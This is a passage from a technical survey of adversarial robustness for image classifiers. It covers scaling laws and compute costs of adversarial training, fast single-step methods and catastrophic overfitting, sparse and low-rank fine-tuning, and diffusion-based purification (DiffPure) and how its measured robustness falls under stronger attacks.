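A loss of 7.6 points means 76 more mistakes per 1,000 images when nobody is attacking. The figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by training on attacked images. Bunzel took the undefended results from public libraries and earlier papers, whereas many of the robust networks were trained on millions of extra synthetic images. With equal data, the gap might be wider. But the averages include models from as early as 2018, and recent ones lose less.

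### What 320 CIFAR-10 networks gained from more computation

Debenedetti and colleagues asked how long robust accuracy could keep rising if researchers simply spent more. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The networks had between 36 and 266 million weights and trained for 100 or 400 passes through the data, with one to ten attack steps. Some used a million synthetic images and some used none. The group divided the runs into 19 ranges of computation, took the best AutoAttack result in each, and fitted the curve

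$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}$$

With this exponent, accuracy grows very slowly with computation. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Raising it to 66% would take about 14,000 times the computation. That figure is very uncertain, because an exponent that rounds to 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015. At 0.015, the same gain would take about 600 times the computation. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95.

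The constant 50.86 works only if FLOPs are measured in some unit much larger than single operations. If they were counted singly, the formula would give about 80% robust accuracy for the study's largest runs, but its best network reached 60.14%. The formula also fits less well than the one for emissions, with an R² of 0.76 compared with 0.95.

Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra computation raises accuracy less in adversarial training than in standard training, for which they rely on earlier studies. Their own results suggest that a shortage of data caused part of the slow growth in accuracy, since accuracy rose faster with computation in the runs with synthetic images. Those runs used a million synthetic images, which is few by later standards.

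They also had trouble reproducing an earlier paper's result of 63.58%. With the same network and settings, they reached 59.92%, even though they checked their code against the original. This 3.7-point difference is larger than the gain their curve predicts from ten times the computation. Repeating runs to measure such variation would have been impractical because one 400-pass run of the largest network took more than 16 days on four V100 graphics processors, or over 1,500 GPU-hours.

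### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues used much more data. They made 238 training runs, with networks of 6 to 316 million weights and seven sets of synthetic images of different quality. In the runs used to fit the laws, the networks saw up to 100 million images, nearly all of them only once. The group tried three ways of fitting the results and reached similar conclusions with each. The second gives the loss under attack as

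$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

$$B' = 9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as it trains on more images. The third, $E'$, remains however large the network and the number of images become. Image quality is represented by $q$, the FID between the synthetic and real images, where lower values mean better images. Robust accuracy is roughly $1.26 - 0.75L$, measured with 40-step PGD, which gives results about a point higher than AutoAttack.

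For the network with 366 million weights and 500 million training images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56 when $q = 1.65$, the value for the best image generator in the study. Their sum, 0.70, corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the 73.71% that the network reached under AutoAttack. The third term, which neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce, makes up four-fifths of the loss.

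The other two terms also shrink slowly. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Halving both multiplies the computation by roughly 370.

The laws are more useful for dividing a fixed amount of computation between weights and images. When the synthetic images are good, the two should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the 2023 record network, WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20% less training computation. With the same computation as the 2023 network, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older one, which had 267 million. A smaller network also needs less computation each time it is used, and the laws predict that halving the best size increases training computation by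 only about 10%.

Their record of 73.71% took about seven times the 2023 compute budget and gained 2.1 points over the 79-million-weight network. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.015, close to the 0.01 of Debenedetti and colleagues. In both studies, extra computation brought small gains on CIFAR-10, although better use of data raised the whole curve by more than ten points.

### The forecast for human-level robustness

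To estimate the human accuracy that the curve would have to reach, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. If people also recognise every image that the network got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%. According to the forecast, a network would need about $10^{30}$ FLOPs to reach that level, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics processors. At the same speed, the record run would need about 940 GPU-hours, though training rarely uses a processor's full speed.

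The exact size of the forecast is not very reliable. It extends the curve by nine powers of ten beyond the largest run and assumes an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. The target is also close to the curve's ceiling of about 90%, where cutting the computation from $10^{30}$ to $10^{27}$ lowers the predicted accuracy by only 1.3 points, so a slightly different fit would move the forecast by several powers of ten. With images of the quality available in the study, the same formula levels off at about 84%, below the target.

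The ceiling seems to come partly from the test. With help from GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed their original label. In some, the attack had drawn convincing features of another animal. The same problem arises when an attacker can erase a faint scratch within the budget. Without the 727 images, the record network scores 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%. The human figures are generous because the attacks targeted the network, not the people, and the three people knew the dataset well.

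### The CIFAR-10 record since 2024

The 73.71% network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in April 2026. Bunzel instead ranks first the version that was modified after training, using the method from *MeanSparse* (2024). That ranking relies on the modified version's AutoAttack result, and its lead disappears under the stronger attack on record.

The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues is a better candidate for a new record, with an accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. They trained two sizes, ViT-B and ViT-L, with ten-step TRADES and 50 million synthetic images on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's accelerator chips. The hours below are calculated from the training speeds they report.

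| Network | Passes through CIFAR-10 | Hours | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2,000 | 2.6 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 7.9 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L | 2,000 | 8.5 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L | 10,000 | 43 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

When both took about eight hours to train, the smaller network with the longer schedule did slightly better than the larger one with the shorter schedule, which fits the advice of Bartoldson and colleagues. The best result took 16 times as long to train as the fastest and scored 3.7 points higher. Clean accuracy also rose, so more computation can recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

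Wu and colleagues used fewer distinct synthetic images than Bartoldson and colleagues, and their images were of lower quality, so a transformer trained on the better images might perform even better. Their record is based only on AutoAttack, which may not be the strongest test, as MeanSparse shows. They acknowledge that many researchers lack the computing resources for such experiments.

### Bills for ImageNet and larger collections

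On ImageNet, extra computation has improved robustness much more. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* compares the training computation of several robust networks with that of its own networks, which were trained on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a set of more than a billion web images with captions. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Training images | Images seen | Computation (10¹⁹) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
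|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | ImageNet | 128 million | 1.8 | 77.0 | 57.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 384 million | 5.3 | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 384 million | 5.3 | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 39.6 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| ViT-g | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 63.4 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The first network's compute figure is low partly because it started from pretrained weights, and the table leaves out the compute used to train them. It scored within a point of the ordinary ConvNeXt-L with a third of the adversarial training. A team with a limited budget can therefore do much less training itself by starting from weights that someone else has trained.

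ViT-g used 12 times the computation of Swin-L and scored 11.4 points higher. Training on full-size images with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times the computation of Swin-L. Instead, ViT-g trained first on images shrunk to 84 pixels a side, with two attack steps, and then briefly on larger images with three. In tests with a smaller network, shrinking the images to 112 pixels during the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Even with these reductions, training at this scale takes on the order of thousands of processor-days.

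The gains depended on having more varied images. On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H more than tripled the computation but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 54.7% to 54.9%. Adding ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of labelled photographs, raised ViT-L's accuracy to 56.1% with no extra computation. With DataComp-1B, ViT-H reached 68.2%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

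Synthetic images have helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues described the improvements from earlier attempts on ImageNet as limited. In their own runs, the loss swung up and down, which led to overfitting, and they proposed ways to reduce the swings. A factory or hospital that hopes to replace scarce images with synthetic ones can't assume that the CIFAR-10 gains will carry over.

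The totals in the table are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because they appear to count only forward passes and to treat each multiplication-addition pair as one operation. Multiplying them by about five makes them roughly comparable. Swin-L then comes to about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, a sixth of the total for the 73.71% network on CIFAR-10. That network took more computation despite its tiny images because it was trained on more of them, with ten attack steps for each instead of three.

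### How many domains repay a robust backbone?

An organisation with several image domains can train one robust backbone and fine-tune it for each domain, or run adversarial training separately on each. Let $S$ be the cost of ordinary training on the large source collection, $T$ the cost of ordinary training on one target domain, and $F$ the cost of fine-tuning the backbone for one domain. With ten-step attacks, robust pretraining costs $11S$ and adversarial training on each target costs $11T$. For $n$ domains, the shared backbone is cheaper when

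$$11S + nF < 11nT, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n > \frac{11S}{11T-F}$$

As an illustration, suppose that the source run takes 100 times as much computation as a target run, so $S = 100T$, and that fine-tuning takes as much as ordinary training on the target, so $F = T$. The break-even point is then $1100T/10T = 110$ domains, where both approaches take $1210T$. A company with three products would use $1103T$ if it trained its own backbone, but only $33T$ if it did three separate runs. These values are invented, and real ones could differ greatly.

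Using a published backbone, such as the freely downloadable weights from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, removes the first term. The company with three products would need $3T$ instead of $33T$, and reuse would take less computation from the first domain onward. Making an existing public model robust, as FARE did with CLIP, can also take far less computation than $11S$.

The calculation assumes that fine-tuning preserves robustness, but retraining the whole network on clean images can remove it, and freezing the features keeps only part of it. Keeping more requires including attacks in the fine-tuning, which raises $F$. If fine-tuning with attacks takes half as many updates as training from scratch, $F$ is $5.5T$ and the break-even point rises from 110 domains to 200. If it takes just as many, $F$ is $11T$ and even a ready-made backbone saves no computation, so the only reason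 to use one is that it may improve accuracy.

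## Cheaper adversarial training and what it gives up

The break-even calculations for shared backbones assumed ten-step attacks, which take up most of the computation in each update. Researchers have tried to reduce training computation by using fewer or less demanding attack steps, or by training only a small share of the network's weights.

### "Free" training uses each backward pass twice

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed the separate passes for the attack. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the pixels at little extra cost. Their method works as follows:

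1. Run one forward and one backward pass on a batch of images with the current perturbation added.
2. Use the weight gradient to update the network and the pixel gradient to move the perturbation one step, clipped to the budget.
3. Repeat this $m$ times on the same batch, then use the last perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

Free adversarial training uses each minibatch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$, so it makes as many updates as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with $m=8$, training took 13.1 hours, compared with 13.0 for ordinary training and 90.3 for adversarial training with seven-step PGD. The free network had 86.0% accuracy on clean images and 46.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD-trained network.

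The drawback is that the network trains on each batch many times in a row and makes fewer passes through the data. Raising $m$ from 2 to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 83.9% but raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 33.9% to 46.3%.

On ImageNet, free training of a ResNet-50 took about two days on four P100 graphics processors. With perturbations of up to 2/255, the network reached 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% under PGD attack. At 4/255, free training was less accurate than ordinary adversarial training with two PGD steps, which Shafahi and colleagues also ran. Ordinary training took 174 hours instead of 50, but accuracy was 36.3% instead of 31.8% under attack and four points higher on clean images. Free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, reached 36.0% under attack in about 120 hours. For about equal robustness, free training therefore saved closer to a third of the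 training time than the two-thirds suggested by the ResNet-50 comparison.

### One attack step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to the fast gradient sign method, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. They changed where the step begins:

$$\delta=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),y\big)\Big)$$

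The starting noise $\eta$ at each pixel is a random value between −ε and ε, and the step size α is 1.25ε. With a single attack step, an epoch takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

With this method, a CIFAR-10 network reached 45% accuracy under PGD after 6.3 minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor. Earlier reports gave 10 hours for free training and about 80 for PGD. The attack explains only a small part of that difference, because Wong and colleagues also used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which together let a network learn in far fewer epochs. With the same techniques, seven-step PGD took 17.5 minutes to reach 45%, so the faster attack cut training time by a factor of about 2.8.

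The next table shows longer runs with those techniques, at 8/255. PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts supplied the robust accuracy.

| Training attack | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
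| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' own table, single-step training took less than a fifth of the time PGD training did, but its accuracy on adversarial images was 4.6 points lower. They nevertheless describe it as just as effective.

On ImageNet, single-step training took 12.1 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, and free training took 52.2 hours. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, both networks reached about 43% accuracy under attack, but the single-step network had lower clean accuracy, at 60.9% compared with 64.4%.

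### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the single-step runs ended with no robustness at all, and their clean accuracy gives no hint of it. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network goes on resisting the single-step attack it trains on, while its accuracy under PGD falls to about zero within an epoch or two. (In the slow start that epsilon-scheduling cures, by contrast, the network fails to learn the task in the first place.)

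Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches to observe catastrophic overfitting. Between two successive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weaker three-step attack rose to 86% at the same time, so a test using only that attack would have missed the collapse.

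The usual explanation for the collapse is the shape of the loss around each image. A single large step finds a harmful perturbation only if the loss keeps rising along the whole step. If every training attack lands at about the same distance from the image, the network can lower its loss by becoming accurate at that distance while the loss still peaks closer to the image. The training attack is then harmless, and the network is in effect training on clean images, but PGD still finds the peak because it takes small steps. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255, which resisted single steps of 6/255 much better than steps of 2/255.

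A random start helps because it varies the perturbations that the attacks produce. But a step of 16/255 brings the problem back, because clipping then leaves almost every pixel changed by the maximum the budget allows.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a network with a planted backdoor. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that during the collapse the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with the one about the loss surface, because they describe what the network learns once the training attack stops working.

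Pan asks why training doesn't repair the damage. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the network back towards the robust weights. The evidence that the loss is nearly flat along this line is good, although it comes from one small network on CIFAR-10. The flatness doesn't explain why the weights move towards collapse in the first place.

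### The remedies and their price

The remedy that takes the least computation is to watch for the collapse and stop training when it happens. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch at the end of each epoch and kept the network from before robust accuracy dropped. This worked for the run whose training attacks start from the original image, but the network reached only 38.9% robust and 71.1% clean accuracy because training had ended early.

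Other remedies are meant to prevent the collapse. GradAlign penalises the network when the gradient changes direction within the budget. N-FGSM adds more starting noise and leaves out the clipping. ELLE trains the network to keep its loss nearly linear around each image. AAER, the method in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), penalises "abnormal" attacked images, whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. A few of these appear before the collapse, which the paper claims AAER can eliminate with negligible extra computation.

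Pan's own remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The average changes slowly and was still robust when the current weights had collapsed. The base method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images, collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest other fast methods and about two hours for PGD training.

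The reset is sensitive to its threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and accuracy ended at 7.9%. The reset also fails with plain single-step training, where the average eventually collapses too.

### Safe settings differ between datasets

Pan compares the new method with results from a 2026 benchmark of fast methods. All the networks are about the same size and were trained for 100 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255. The figures show robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, and the standard deviation between runs where it exceeds 2 points.

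| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| PGD training, averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 |
| Pan's method | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 ± 3.3 | 10.2 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| AAER with added noise | 47.4 | 22.7 | 8.7 ± 11.7 |
| Free | 44.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
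| One step from a random start | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 21.4 ± 2.2 | 16.3 |

NuAT has the best CIFAR-10 score of the established methods, but it loses about half its lead-group robustness on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It arranges the differences between a batch's clean and attacked outputs in a matrix and penalises the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). Pan's method uses the same penalty and has the same weakness. At the penalty strength that works on CIFAR-10, it scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny ImageNet. It reached the scores in the table only after Pan cut the penalty to about a third of that strength for CIFAR-100 and about a quarter for Tiny ImageNet.

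The three datasets all contain small photographs. Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST, a collection of small tissue images, which is further from the source domain. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 36.5 / 0.4 | 16.0 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 74.9 / 1.9 | 49.4 / 15.5 |
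| AAER | 81.4 / 1.9 | 48.3 / 17.2 |
| SORA | 84.9 / 35.5 | 57.3 / 18.6 |

N-FGSM and AAER, which score over 47% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, have almost no robustness on PathMNIST's tissue images. Teymourian and colleagues had tested each method with the best settings from earlier work. They then searched for better ones, and report that some methods had no setting that worked on PathMNIST, while others had settings that worked there but did much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. They attribute the difficulty to finer textures, more similar classes and unequal class sizes. Factory images often have all three traits.

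SORA, their own method, adjusts the step size as training proceeds. It compares the pixel gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. The second comes almost free from the pass that updates the weights. Let $v$ be a running average of their agreement, equal to 1 when the two gradients are the same. The largest step in the next batch is

$$\alpha^{*}=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

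on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. SORA draws the step for each pixel and colour channel at random between 0 and $\alpha^{*}$. At ε = 8/255, the limit stays at its maximum of 16/255 as long as $v$ is above about 0.68. If $v$ falls to 0.5, the limit drops to about 10/255. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at the maximum for nearly the whole run, but on PathMNIST it kept moving. A fixed step that is safe on photographs can therefore be too large on tissue.

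Without the adjustment, accuracy on PathMNIST under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random draw lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the variety that Teymourian and colleagues stress seems to matter less than the step size. PGD-10 is also a weaker test here than AutoAttack, under which SORA's accuracy is ten points lower.

SORA avoided collapse on all six datasets and four kinds of network with the same settings, which is the best evidence so far that a fast training recipe can carry over between domains. Two of the datasets were medical and none was industrial. Pan had no collapses in four runs, but calculates that this is consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Pan also describes one run of the base method in which PGD-10 accuracy stayed high on held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared. A team that uses fast training on a new domain should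 therefore expect to repeat the run several times, and to test the finished network with AutoAttack as well as monitoring it with PGD. The extra runs and tests use up some of the computation that fast training saves.

### Training fewer weights saves memory, not time

The second approach keeps the attack unchanged and updates only part of the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a pair of thin trainable matrices beside each large weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-32 pair has $2\times 768\times 32 = 49{,}152$ weights, about 8% of the original number.

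*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) proposes SAFT, a method that adds no matrices. SAFT first runs one epoch of adversarial training and records the average gradient magnitude for each weight. It then fine-tunes only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in the main layers and leaves the rest at their pretrained values. In a vision transformer, ViT-B, the top 5% of weights received 68% of the total gradient.

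They measured the time per update on one RTX 4090 graphics processor while fine-tuning an ordinary ImageNet ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then used it to calculate the hours for 40 epochs.

| Method | Weights trained | Peak memory (GiB) | Hours | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 85.2 million | 6.55 | 4.86 | 85.0 | 41.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 6.13 | 7.08 | 79.5 | 38.6 |
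| SAFT | 3.1 million | 5.58 | 4.84 | 82.6 | 41.6 |

SAFT trains less than 4% of the weights but saves only about a minute, because each PGD step needs the gradient for the pixels, which has to pass back through every layer, frozen or not. By Bartoldson and colleagues' measure, an update with ten attack steps takes 23 units of computation, and only about one is used for the weight gradients. Freezing every weight would therefore save about 4%. An ordinary training update takes three units, so the same freeze would save up to a third.

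SAFT doesn't save even that 4%, because the weights it selects are scattered through the large matrices, so the processor computes the full gradient and then discards most of it. The 4.84 hours correspond to exactly 40 epochs, so they appear to leave out the epoch that selects the weights. Adding it would bring the total to about 4.96 hours, slightly more than full training takes.

LoRA is 46% slower than full training, and Wang and colleagues give no reason. Its extra matrices are used in every forward and backward pass, including those in each attack step. They add only about 5% to the number of weights, so the extra arithmetic alone can't explain the slowdown. The main cause is probably that graphics processors handle many small operations less efficiently than a few large ones. If so, better software might remove much of the slowdown.

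SAFT does save memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each weight it trains, and SAFT requires them only for the selected weights. The saving here is about 1 GiB, or 15%. It grows with the size of the network, and might determine whether a large backbone fits on a small team's only processor.

### Accuracy on other images

On Tiny ImageNet, LoRA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 4.9%, compared with 14.9% for full training and 14.3% for SAFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA fails as the new task becomes less similar to the pretraining images, but the larger number of classes, 200 instead of CIFAR-10's ten, seems a likelier cause. The backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so CIFAR-10 is if anything less similar to the pretraining images.

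They also tested the fine-tuned networks on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, two of the datasets in OODRobustBench, and on heavily corrupted images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20.

| Images | Full training | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 72.8 / 25.1 | 66.5 / 27.1 | 70.0 / 28.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 60.6 / 22.5 | 56.8 / 23.3 | 59.1 / 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 69.6 / 25.2 | 65.5 / 26.8 | 68.3 / 27.9 |
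| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 43.8 / 11.4 | 41.8 / 11.4 | 43.8 / 12.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, corrupted | 19.5 / 2.6 | 17.0 / 0.9 | 17.7 / 2.8 |

SAFT has the highest accuracy under attack in every row, 0.2 to 3.2 points above full training. But its accuracy under PGD-20 was 44.4% on the original CIFAR-10 test images and 16 points lower on CIFAR-10.1, a fresh sample of photographs.

LoRA's results suggest that part of the advantage comes from freezing weights at all, rather than from choosing which ones to freeze. On CIFAR-10.1, about 40% of the correct answers from both LoRA and SAFT remain correct under attack, compared with 34% for full training. A network that stays closer to its pretrained state may rely less on details specific to the new training images. The leads are small, though, and PGD-20 was the only attack Wang and colleagues ran on the shifted images.

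The results also do not show whether weights selected in one domain would work in another. The selections made with different attacks on CIFAR-10 overlapped by 83% to 92%, but Wang and colleagues did not compare selections made on different datasets. About half of the important weights also changed during training. For now, each new domain needs its own selection epoch, which adds little computation.

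### Does efficient training make networks more vulnerable?

*No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that making training more efficient generally makes models less secure. Its image experiments used ordinary training, without attacks, and saved computation either by training on a small set of especially informative images or by fine-tuning a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch on more data. They therefore don't test the adversarial training methods above.

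They matched each efficient network with a less efficient one of nearly equal clean accuracy and ran PGD on both. They then measured the average number of PGD steps at which each network still gave the correct answer.

| Images and network | More images of low value | Fewer images of high value | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.85 | 1.33 | 3.58 | 1.00 |
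| CIFAR-10, Swin | 0.70 | 0.18 | 3.22 | 0.11 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20.89 | 10.46 | 14.03 | 3.64 |
| PubFig83 (faces), ResNet-18 | 2.34 | 1.30 | 1.83 | 0.41 |

The efficient network fails after fewer attack steps in all eight pairs. But the number of steps measures how quickly an undefended network fails, and a network that lasts four steps instead of one is still no use against an attacker who can take fifty. The step count can't be converted into robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The image sets also differ in both the number and kind of images, so comparing them can't show that having fewer images causes the harm.

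Attempts to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training have had mixed results. Free training on ImageNet and the single-step method of 2020 both had robust accuracy four to five points lower than training with more attack steps. Pan's later method matched averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets, with about half the compute. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary pretrained backbones with attacks and showed that pretraining doesn't have to be a weakness.

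Image selection is the part of the study most relevant to adversarial training, because a factory might try to shorten that training by keeping only the most informative pictures of each defect. Liu and colleagues ranked images by how much they helped clean accuracy, so a set chosen this way may leave out images that matter under attack. Testing this would require adversarially training one network on the selected images and another on all of them, then attacking both at the same budget.

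## Filters that clean the image before classification

Purification puts a filter in front of the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas even the fastest forms of adversarial training change it. A factory could therefore keep its existing classifier, and one filter might serve several classifiers. The filter has to run on every image, so the computation moves from training to use.

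### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built the best-known filter of this kind, DiffPure, from diffusion models that others had trained to generate images. It works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image, up to a chosen time $t^*$ on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise).
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. At each step the model estimates the remaining noise, removes a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. With steps of 0.001, a $t^*$ of 0.1 takes 100 steps.
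3. Give the result to the ordinary classifier.

As in AdvRAD, the noisy image is a weighted mix of the incoming image and Gaussian noise. The noise has a variance of 1 − α, where α falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues used $t^*=0.1$, where α is about 0.90. Diffusion models usually scale brightness to run from −1 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, or 41 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8 levels.

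### What the noise does to a crack or a lesion

More noise makes attacked images harder to tell from clean ones, and Nie and colleagues prove that the two distributions move closer together as $t^*$ grows. But more noise also destroys detail. Their second theorem limits how far the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ can end up from the original image $x$, with high probability:

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1+\gamma\,C_2$$

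Here δ is the attack, and γ grows with $t^*$. The constant $C_1$ depends on the number of pixels and the confidence level, and $C_2$ depends on the size of the model's estimates. The bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where the filter does nothing, so an engineer can't use it to choose $t^*$. It is also loose, since for a CIFAR-10 image at $t^*=0.1$ the second term alone is more than seven times the size of the largest permitted attack. In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

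A hairline crack shows why this choice is harder in a factory. Suppose the crack is one pixel wide, 30 pixels long and 12 levels darker than the metal in all three colour channels. Noise of 41 levels hides it at any single pixel, but someone who knew where to look could average along its length, which would make it stand out from the noise by about 2.6 standard deviations. A three-by-three-pixel lesion with the same contrast would stand out by only 1.4. By the same calculation, an attack that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels would stand out by about 10.

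Noise strong enough to hide the attack would therefore hide the crack first. A diffusion model trained on many cracked parts may then redraw the crack, while one trained only on sound parts will probably replace it with an undamaged surface. AdvRAD uses this second effect to find defects.

### Why DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

Nie and colleagues originally reported that DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the same comparison, the best network of that design adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 67.79% clean and 40.93% robust accuracy. They measured robust accuracy on only 512 images per dataset because the attacks took so long.

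The attacks are slow because they must follow the gradient back through every denoising step, and storing all those steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the gradient without storing the steps, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) avoided the solver by computing the gradient directly through a few large denoising steps that remove the same amount of noise as the many small ones. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged over 20 random draws at each step.

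The table shows results for the same filter and the same classifier design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first row is a static evaluation. In the second row, the attacker computes the gradient as if the filter returned its input unchanged.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.58 |
| Gradient that ignores the filter | 81.40 |
| PGD, adjoint method | 74.38 |
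| AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.64 |
| AutoAttack, a few large steps | 63.60 |
| PGD, a few large steps | 46.84 |

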